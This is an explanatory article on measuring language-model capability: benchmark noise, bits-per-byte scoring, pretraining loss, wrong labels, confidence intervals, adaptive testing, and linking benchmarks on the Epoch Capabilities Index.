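The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of pairs that the small models ranked correctly. Signal or noise alone predicted that share poorly. For 1-billion-parameter models, the ratio was 28 on TriviaQA but only 1.2 on GSM8K, so the gap between the best and worst of the 25 models on GSM8K was hardly larger than the random variation in one model's score.

Removing questions can make a test better at ranking models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and the 16 subjects with the highest ratios ranked pairs of models correctly 2.6 percentage points more often than the full test. The advantage might be smaller for models that weren't used to select the subjects. Averaging each model's score over several checkpoints also improved the rankings on most tests.

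Replacing the usual score with bits per byte made the largest difference. The table shows how often the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two 1-billion-parameter models would rank higher. It also shows the relative error when Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Pairs ranked correctly: usual score | Pairs ranked correctly: bits per byte | Prediction error: usual score | Prediction error: bits per byte |
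|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 89% | 92% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MATH | 51% | 90% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 60% | 62% | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 82% | 83% | 3.5% | 18.6% |

With the usual score, small models were no better than chance at ranking larger ones on GSM8K and MATH. Scoring in bits per byte made these tests useful, even though the small models could solve hardly any of the problems. Across all 30 benchmarks, bits per byte improved the rankings on 90% and the predictions on 73%, but it made predictions much worse on SQuAD and Jeopardy.

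The improvement in ranking depends partly on how Heineman and colleagues define a correct ranking, which is one where small and large models come in the same order on the same score. The 90% for MATH therefore means that results from small models predicted which large model would assign higher probability to the correct solutions, which is not quite the same as predicting which would solve more problems.

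*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) sets a stricter goal. It uses the same 25 text collections but ranks the large models by their accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The aim is to predict that ranking from small models of 4 to 90 million parameters without giving them any of the tests. The paper notes that loss on general text, the obvious alternative, correlates poorly with test results at such small sizes.

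Ai2 has since used its findings to develop its next models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 worked out which benchmarks gave a usable signal at small model sizes and found substitute scores for them. It ran more questions on noisy benchmarks, left some out of the average and dropped others.

Even with a reliable test, a poorly designed experiment can lead developers to choose the wrong training data. When developers compare collections of text, they usually train all their small models with the same settings, such as the learning rate, but later tune the large model's settings to its training text. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) argues that research on choosing data ignores this difference. A collection might score worse in the small models only because the shared settings suited it badly.

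Scoring details can even reverse a decision. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text, using the same tests scored in two ways. One method hid the answer options and measured accuracy, while the other listed them by letter and measured answer probability. The text collection that ranked first under one method ranked last under the other, and the two rankings disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs (a correlation of −0.6, where −1 means a complete reversal).

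In the rest of the study, the researchers found that each method combined a good choice with a bad one. For small models, they recommend leaving the answer options out of the prompt, including five solved examples, and measuring the probability of each answer, adjusted for length. They caution that they have no independent way to know which setup is best, since a score can rise smoothly during training and still measure something too narrow to matter.

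### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The same idea works without questions. An evaluator can take ordinary text that the model has not seen and measure the probability the model assigns to each token, given the preceding text. Averaging the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities gives the loss, or log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A lower loss is better.

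Developers calculate loss for the base model, the model produced by pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Every token is a small test, so a million tokens of text provide a million measurements, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

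In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen portion of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

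Loss can show differences between models that are too small for any test with right and wrong answers to register. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.903 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, which correspond to typical probabilities of 40.5% and 41.6% per token. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, that difference makes the correct text about 500 billion times as probable under GPT-4.5.

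#### What the loss leaves out

Loss describes only the base model, so it misses the effects of reinforcement learning and other later training, which teaches a model to reason through problems and use tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, however, the best OpenAI model's score on the mock AIME rose from 1% to over 90%.

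Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point in December using Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. If developers had agreed to stop at a certain loss, they could have ruled out GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

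Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used a simple statistical fit to predict each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At equal loss, models gained 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

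Comparisons between developers are harder still. Anthropic published a loss curve too, but each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even the points on OpenAI's curve may not all be comparable with each other. The company changed how its models split text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this.

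OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of code, and critics point out that recent models have trained on more code than older ones. Ivanov found that the type of text, such as code or web pages, made little difference for the open models. A developer could also raise a model's loss on purpose to stay within a limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable.

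Evaluators could not tell what a model can do from its loss alone, even if the loss were honest and comparable, because it averages over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Evaluators still have to test a model with a loss of 0.85 on word problems to find out whether it can solve them.

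### Wrong labels and real lapses

When a strong model fails an easy question, the model may have made a mistake or the label (the stored answer) may be wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 20 have wrong labels. One model makes a single real mistake and another makes ten. If both also lose a point on every faulty question, they score 97.9% and 97.0%, and the difference looks negligible. Removing the faulty questions shows that the second model fails ten times as often as the first.

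Relabelled tests such as GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of GSM8K, make such differences visible. MMLU-Redux is a similar relabelling of MMLU. Heineman and colleagues report that it showed errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects.

Checking every label is slow, so a reviewer can start with the questions that strong models are hardly more likely than weak ones to answer correctly. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of these questions have wrong labels. That makes sense, because better models should do no better on a question whose stored answer is wrong.

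A low signal-to-noise ratio is a weaker clue to errors. Heineman and colleagues point out that 10 of the 20 error-ridden subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But with 57 subjects, an overlap of about seven would be expected by chance, and an overlap of ten or more would occur roughly one time in 12.

Repeating a failed question also helps. If a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 attempts, its failures are lapses. If it gives the same answer every time and that answer is marked wrong, the label may be wrong, but the question may also contain a trap. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one such trap question in GSM8K, so a person has to decide whether the label is wrong.

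Epoch AI compares failures of this kind to human cognitive biases, in which someone answers without thinking carefully. It suspects they matter little in practice, because models doing larger tasks should become better at catching their own mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes with visible consequences, such as a program that crashes, but a wrong figure in a long report may go unnoticed.

Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A second model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so 90% of the time. On an ordinary benchmark, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

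Measuring very low failure rates takes many questions with reliable labels. A model that fails one question in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 in a row correctly, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 correct answers with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

### Whether to drop old tests

The most obvious reason to drop a basic test is that it no longer separates the best models. Another is contamination, which weakens even the test's use for catching regressions, since a model might reproduce a memorized answer after losing the ability to solve the problem. Changing the names and numbers in the problems reduces this risk, but the new answers need checking.

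Cost is a weaker objection for tests with short answers. If a model uses 500 tokens per question, 1,000 school word problems take 500,000 tokens, half of what Epoch AI allows for a single attempt at one FrontierMath problem. The larger expense is the time people spend maintaining the test and investigating failures.

When evaluators stop running old tests, the missing results can be mistaken for weak performance. In a 2026 extension of the ECI to four kinds of skill, one kind corresponded mainly to older question-answering tests. Evaluators had last run the eight most characteristic of these tests on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and most of those models already scored around 90%. People appear to outperform AI on this skill only because nobody has tested a current frontier model on those eight benchmarks.

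Running each new frontier model once on a few of these tests would close the gap at little cost. A sensible selection would include tests with many old scores, which allow the best comparisons with earlier models, and would use relabelled versions where they exist. Evaluators should also run the same model on the original version at least once, because old scores on the faulty questions are not directly comparable with new scores on the corrected ones.

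## Choosing between a few hard tasks and many easier ones

A new benchmark can seldom include many very hard tasks. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 41 private problems, most of which took a mathematician several weeks to write, while MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Luck has a large effect on a score from 41 tasks, whereas a score from thousands of easy tasks is precise but nearly the same for all strong models. To decide which measures a model better, an evaluator needs to know how fast the expected score rises with capability and how much actual scores vary around it.

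### Steep and shallow tests

Epoch AI uses this formula for the response curve of every benchmark in its Capabilities Index (ECI):

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, using a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

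WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but very different slopes. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
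| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Two models with index scores of 145 and 150 would be 10 percentage points apart on WeirdML and 24 apart on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI, the steeper test, separates them much more clearly. It also saturates sooner. The best open models gained 13.3 index points a year in Ivanov's data, and at that pace they would go from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

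Scores on a test often rise gradually as models improve because its tasks vary widely in difficulty, so an improving model solves only a few more at a time. Test designers can therefore influence how steeply scores rise by choosing tasks of similar or mixed difficulty.

### How much of a score is luck

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. If a model scores *p* on *n* tasks, the typical distance between its score and the share of the whole pool it would solve is the standard error:

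standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. For a model that scores 50%, the formula gives these values:

| Test | Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 7.8 points | ±15 points |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 6.1 points | ±12 points |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 285 | 3.0 points | ±6 points |
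| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 points | ±0.8 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

The interval treats the 41 Tier 4 problems as a random sample from an imaginary larger pool. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of them, and someone interested only in those 41 problems can ignore the pool. But most people read the score as evidence about research mathematics in general, which makes the problems a sample. Because the problem writers chose topics that interested them, the sample isn't random, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

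The standard error is also larger when tasks are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34, which means the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. The seven Erdős conjectures about sets with distinct pairwise sums may also be related, because one new idea could conceivably settle them all.

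#### Small tests need exact intervals

The standard formula for the uncertainty in a benchmark score relies on the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of tasks but find that it usually understates the uncertainty badly on small ones. They advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

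Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős conjectures. The formula gives a 95% interval from −1% to 7% for this result, even though a success rate can't be negative. An exact binomial calculation gives roughly 0.4% to 10%. The other four models solved none, which is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 4%.

Epoch AI's results page for this benchmark shows error bars of one standard error in each direction, which for Astra would run from about 1% to 5%. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that such bars encourage overconfident conclusions, but it still favors any error bars over none, since only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included a statistical test.

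In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 13% by solving six of 48 problems, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI noted that the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro's two runs differed on four problems, so a one-problem lead doesn't show that it is better at mathematics.

Even a difference of 30 percentage points can be inconclusive. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 11 of the 20 that it didn't. By the standard formula, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which most researchers would call significant. But under an exact test, 18 successes scattered at random over 48 problems would be split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. That supports Epoch AI's judgement that the difference was not significant.

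### What one task is worth

A precise score is useful only if the score changes with capability. Around a model's level, one extra index point raises the expected score by slope × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the standard error of the score by this amount gives the standard error of the capability estimate:

standard error of capability = 1 / √(*n* × slope² × *p*(1 − *p*))

Each task provides information equal to slope² × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving it. This is greatest when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. If tasks differ in slope or difficulty, the evaluator adds up the information from each.

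A test made of tasks at a model's level can be more precise than one with seven times as many tasks that are too easy. Suppose every task has a slope of 0.2 and an evaluator can use either 41 tasks exactly at the model's level or 300 tasks that are 20 index points too easy. Each of the 41 provides 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 units of information, for a total of 0.41 and a standard error of about 1.6 index points. The model scores 98% on the easier tasks, so each provides only about 0.0007 units, for a total of 0.21 and a standard error of about 2.2 points.

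| How much too easy the tasks are | Expected score | Tasks needed to match the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 41 |
| 10 points | 88% | 98 |
| 20 points | 98% | 580 |
| 30 points | 99.8% | About 4,200 |

The same numbers apply to tasks that are too hard, with expected scores of 12%, 2% and 0.2%.

Short, easy questions cost little to run, but wrong labels distort the capability estimate far more when the model's score is near the top of the curve. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the model's expected score on the easy test drops from 98.2% to 96.2%, and the evaluator will underestimate its capability by almost four index points. The same share of wrong labels on a test at the model's own level lowers the estimate by only 0.2 points. Adding more questions with the same error rate makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

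Choosing only tasks at the current level also has a drawback, because the test becomes less precise as models improve. Including a wider range of difficulties sacrifices some precision now but keeps the test useful for longer. Suppose one test has 100 tasks of difficulty 150, and another has 50 tasks of difficulty 140 and 50 of difficulty 160, all with a slope of 0.2. For a model at 150, the standard error is 1.0 index points on the first test and 1.5 on the second. For a later model at 165, it is 2.4 on the first and 1.6 on the second.

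In early 2026, METR had too few very long tasks to measure long time horizons precisely. It had far more short tasks, and for many of the long ones it had to guess how long a person would take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because METR had enough evidence that the model could manage tasks of around five hours, but too little to tell where it would start to fail.

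### Running the same tasks again

A score depends on which tasks are in the test and on how each attempt turns out. Attempts vary partly because models generate text with some randomness. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists differences in hardware, the environment a model works in and the evaluation procedure as causes. Repeating a test averages out the variation between attempts, but not the effect of which tasks were chosen.

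For *K* runs of *n* tasks, Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *K*) / *n*

In his example, the model's probability of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance within a task is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

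With 41 tasks, the standard error falls from 7.8 points with one run to 6.4 with two and 5.5 with four, but no number of runs brings it below 4.5. A single run of 82 tasks would also reach 5.5, with half as many attempts. For the same amount of computing, new tasks therefore reduce the error more than repeated runs do. Repeated runs make sense when each new task would take a mathematician weeks to write.

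Four runs of 41 tasks produce 164 answers, but four answers to the same task aren't four independent observations. Using *n* = 164 in the formula therefore gives a standard error that is too small, 3.9 points. The evaluator should first average the answers to each task and then calculate the standard error from the 41 averages.

Another shortcut with drawbacks is to lower the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it always gets right a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between tasks. The total variance for a single run stays the same, but further runs no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the model's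 chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from one third to certainty, its average rises from 67% to 75%.

Repeated runs also help to interpret a very small number of successes. Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures in the benchmark and the other four models solved none, but from that score alone, Astra's lead could easily be luck. Adamczewski and Bloom then had Astra attempt those two problems ten times in all, and it succeeded every time, for less than $300 per attempt. A model equally good at these problems would be very unlikely to fail both, as each of the other four did. So Astra is clearly better at these two problems, though the runs don't show how often it would succeed on similar ones.

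The share of tasks that a model solves at least once rises with the number of attempts, so evaluators can use it to compare models only if every model had the same number of attempts.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

When two models take the same test, an evaluator can compare them task by task. This removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. In Miller's analysis, the benefit depends on how far the same tasks are hard for both models. If their results have the same variance and correlate at 0.5, the paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with twice as many tasks.

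Suppose that model A solves 30 of 41 problems and model B solves 22. The difference is 19.5 points, with a standard error of 10.4 if the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, so the difference is not quite statistically significant. Suppose also that A solved everything B solved and eight more. If the models were equally good, all eight disagreements would favour the same model less than 1% of the time, so A is almost certainly better. But if A solved 19 problems that B missed and B solved 11 that A missed, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. Because the same scores can support such different conclusions, evaluators have good reason to publish results for each task, even when the tasks are secret.

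Before running a comparison, evaluators can calculate how large a difference the test is likely to detect. If two models score around 50% and their results correlate at 0.5, the true gap between them must be about 22 points on Tier 4's 41 problems, 8 points on the 285 problems of Tiers 1–3, or 1.2 points on MMLU to give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. New frontier models often differ by less than 8 points, so Tier 4 was too small to rank closely matched models even before they reached its ceiling.

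### What a larger budget buys

A score also depends on the spending limit for each attempt. The costs of Astra's ten successful attempts at Erdős problems 74 and 126 give a rough idea of the effect. Two of the six solutions to problem 74 cost less than $100, while every solution to problem 126 cost more than $150. With a $100 limit, Astra would have solved an average of a third of a problem per run of the benchmark, for a score of 0.5%. The score would have been 1.7% with a $200 limit and 2.9% with a $300 limit. These estimates assume that Astra would have worked the same way with less money, but it could see how much was left and might have hurried.

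Because Epoch AI used provisional prices for Astra, the attempts that hit the $300 limit accidentally spent $545 to $572 each. Nearly doubling the budget raised the total from two solutions to three.

It is hard to tell how much such results depend on budget and how much on luck. In the benchmark run, Astra failed to prove problem 548 after spending at least $545, but another attempt succeeded for $363. For that problem, starting again was more useful than continuing. Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see a systematic study of how many more problems a model solves with larger budgets or more tries.

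Supporting software can have a similar effect. Scientific American describes a system called IMProofBench that used the same ChatGPT model as a rival entry in a test of research-level proofs. IMProofBench could also query other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck, and it got the best score. A score like this reflects the whole system and its budget, not just the underlying model.

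### Choosing tasks during the test

If tasks near a model's level provide the most information, an evaluator can select them while the test is running. Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann and colleagues applied to models in training, does this in four steps:

1. Fit a difficulty and a slope for every question, using the answers of models that have already taken the test. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models.
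2. Give the new model a first question and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Choose the unused question with the most information at that ability, and update the estimate. A wrong answer generally leads to an easier question and a right answer to a harder one.
4. Stop after a fixed number of questions, or once the standard error is small enough.

On MMLU, this method ranked models more accurately and fluctuated less during training than a random selection with fifty times as many questions. Most of the benefit comes when the test is short. Hofmann and colleagues used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions, the predictions were off by an average of 10 places across their experiments, compared with 20 for ordinary accuracy on ten random questions. With 500 questions, the average errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places,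 respectively.

The method also avoids most mislabelled questions, because they usually have a low slope and provide little information. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 known mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets.

A test of fixed length has more questions than necessary at some stages of training and too few at others. In one experiment, Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. The test needed about 20 HellaSwag questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

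#### Predicting 112 question sets from 16 questions

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues extended the idea to many benchmarks at once. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 sets, such as single MMLU subjects. They fitted a statistical model with one general ability and three more specific ones to the answers of 55 models, then tested it on the other ten, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

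Sixteen well-chosen questions were enough to predict a new model's score on 112 sets it had not taken, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was still between 5 and 6 points. Part of this error is unavoidable because the actual scores were noisy.

Questions differ greatly in how many tokens they use, as well as in how much information they provide. For GPT-4o, an average question from one set of table-reading puzzles uses 60 times as many tokens as an MMLU question about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues divided each question's information by the number of tokens it was expected to use, the tokens needed to reach the 7-point error fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing questions only for their low token use did not work.

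An error of 7 points is small enough for separating weak models from strong ones or choosing which models to test in full, but far too large for ranking frontier models that are two points apart.

#### When adaptive testing fails

Adaptive testing relies on earlier models' answers to rate difficulty, so it works worst at the top of the ladder. If no earlier model has solved a question, the fit can only show that it is harder than the rest. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a new model stronger than all the earlier ones will soon reach these questions, and that the method can't rank them by difficulty. The ratings therefore need regular updates with results from new models. The Erdős conjectures provide almost no data for a fit, because there were only two successes among five models.

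New models can also differ in kind from earlier ones, and Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because they cost more and have extra settings, such as how long to reason. A preliminary check suggested that the results hold for them too, but the omission is a serious gap because nearly all frontier models now reason. The choice of questions also mattered less as the number of questions grew. With 1,024 questions chosen in advance, an ordinary regression fitted separately for each question set did better than the more elaborate method.

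A short adaptive test is more exposed to contamination, since a few memorised answers among 16 questions can shift the whole estimate. Models also answer different questions, so the evaluator cannot compare them task by task. A final ranking should therefore use a fixed set of tasks, even if the evaluator uses an adaptive test to choose which models to include.

### What to choose for each job

A test meant to warn of a new capability needs surprisingly many hard tasks. A model that can solve 2% of problems like the Erdős conjectures still has a one in four chance of solving none of 68. With 150 problems, that chance falls to about 5%. For other purposes, the best choice depends mainly on how high the models being tested will score.

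| Job | Tasks | Runs and budget | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking frontier models | Several hundred of similar difficulty, on which these models score around 50% | The same budget and tools for every model, and repeated runs if new tasks are too expensive | The difference on shared tasks, with a 95% interval |
| Screening small models or training checkpoints | An adaptive selection from a large pool with known difficulties | One short run, stopped at a chosen standard error | An ability estimate and its standard error |
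| Tracking progress over years | A wide spread of difficulty, with overlap between neighbouring tests | Fixed settings, with a few old models rerun whenever the settings change | Capability on a common scale, with an interval |
| Forecasting | The same spread, plus tasks well beyond current models | Several budgets, so that spending and progress stay separate | Scores by date and by budget |
| Warning of a new capability | As many as possible that current models fail and guessing cannot solve | Several attempts with a generous budget | The number solved, and the highest success rate still compatible with the failures |
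| Finding rare lapses | Thousands of easy tasks with carefully checked labels | The settings people use in practice, with failed tasks repeated | The failure rate and its upper limit |

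## Putting all the tests on one scale

LLaMA-65B scored 54% on GSM8K in 2023, and GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME in 2025. GPT-5 is clearly the stronger model, but these scores don't measure how much stronger because they come from different tests. Evaluators use linking to place two tests on one scale, based on the results of models that took both. They can then compare models that never took the same test.

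### A small example

Suppose four models take an easy, a middle and a hard test, but no model takes all three. To keep the arithmetic simple, every test has a slope of 0.2.

| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Resulting capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | – | 100 |
| B | 88% | 27% | – | 110 |
| C | – | 73% | 12% | 120 |
| D | – | – | 50% | 130 |

The response curve turns each score into a distance between model and test on the common scale. A model that scores 50% is level with the test, one that scores 73% is 5 points above it, and one that scores 88% is 10 points above. A score of 27% puts a model 5 points below the test, and a score of 12% puts it 10 points below.

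We arbitrarily set the easy test's difficulty at 100. Model A is level with it, at 100, and B is 10 points higher, at 110. B scored 27% on the middle test, so that test is 5 points above B, at 115. C is 5 points above the middle test, at 120, and the hard test is 10 points above C, at 130. D is level with the hard test, so it is 30 points above A, although A and D have no test in common.

This result depends on B and C, the only models that took two tests. If B had skipped the middle test, the scores would show how D compares with C but not how either compares with A.

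The link would also be weaker if the easy test had been too easy for B. With this slope, a score of 98% puts a model about 19 points above the test, and 99% puts it 23 points above. One lucky answer in a hundred would then move C, D and both harder tests by more than 3 points, compared with only 0.2 points around 50%. GPT-5 mini is a good link between contest problems and harder mathematics because neither of its scores is near 0% or 100%. With medium reasoning effort, it scored 78% on the mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI.

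The example has six scores and six unknown numbers (four capabilities and two difficulties), so a perfect fit exists whatever the scores are. We need more scores to test whether a single scale makes sense. The fit predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test. A score of 80% would suggest that the tests have different slopes or require different abilities.

### The Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the number they would have had if every model had taken every test. They excluded models with three or fewer scores, then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The calculation takes seconds and needs no new test runs. It also uses no release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force newer models to rank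 higher.

Zero on the scale is defined as the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of everyday reasoning. GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Comparing the scale with METR's time horizons tests whether it measures anything beyond the benchmarks used to build it. Capability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on a single benchmark explained a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

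The paper also used the scale to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year as training methods improved. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much capability rises with computing power, which the paper could measure in only three families of Llama models. Depending on the family, the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

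They then simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method usually detected it within two to three months. But it raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without an acceleration. Suppose that 20 of 100 periods contain a real acceleration and the method catches all of them. It would also flag about 30 of the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to prompt further investigation. In the real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below their threshold of 2.

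The scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them and almost all the data come from the flat bottom of the curve. It also counts each benchmark as one test, however many questions it has. Splitting MMLU into two halves would double its weight without adding any information, and adding three near-copies of a coding test would shift the whole scale towards coding.

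### The Epoch Capabilities Index as it stands

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version of this method that Epoch AI keeps up to date. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, but Epoch AI alone owns the index.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the average of a model's capability range as the model's ECI, along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

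The fit assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score, and that they scatter most when the expected score is 50%. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the expected score by 10 percentage points when it is 50%, they would miss by 6 points when it is 90% and by 2 points when it is 99%. Each benchmark has its own amount of scatter, so a noisy one has less influence on the fit. The scatter covers luck, differences in how evaluators ran the test, and any particular strengths or weaknesses that a single number can't represent.

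#### Two anchors

A scale like this has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures all other models relative to them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a step on the scale still depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

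These are some of the values that Epoch AI calculated from its data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | April 2023 | 94.3 | 82.8 to 102.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
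| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The anchors have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors, and Falcon-7B's spans 20 points. Fable 5 scores less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap too small to tell which is better.

Converting an index value back into expected scores makes it easier to interpret. For example, a model at 162.5 should score about 97% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML.

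#### Why old models get new values

The fit uses all the data at once, so a new result can change the values of models that nobody has retested. Suppose a fifth model in the small example scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the middle one. Those scores would put the middle test at 120, while B's scores put it at 115. If all scores count equally, the best compromise is 117.5, which also moves C, D and the hard test up by 2.5 points.

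The anchors can also shift other models' scores. If new data raised the estimate of the underlying gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5%, Epoch AI would still set that gap at 20 points, and a model scoring 162 would drop to 160.5.

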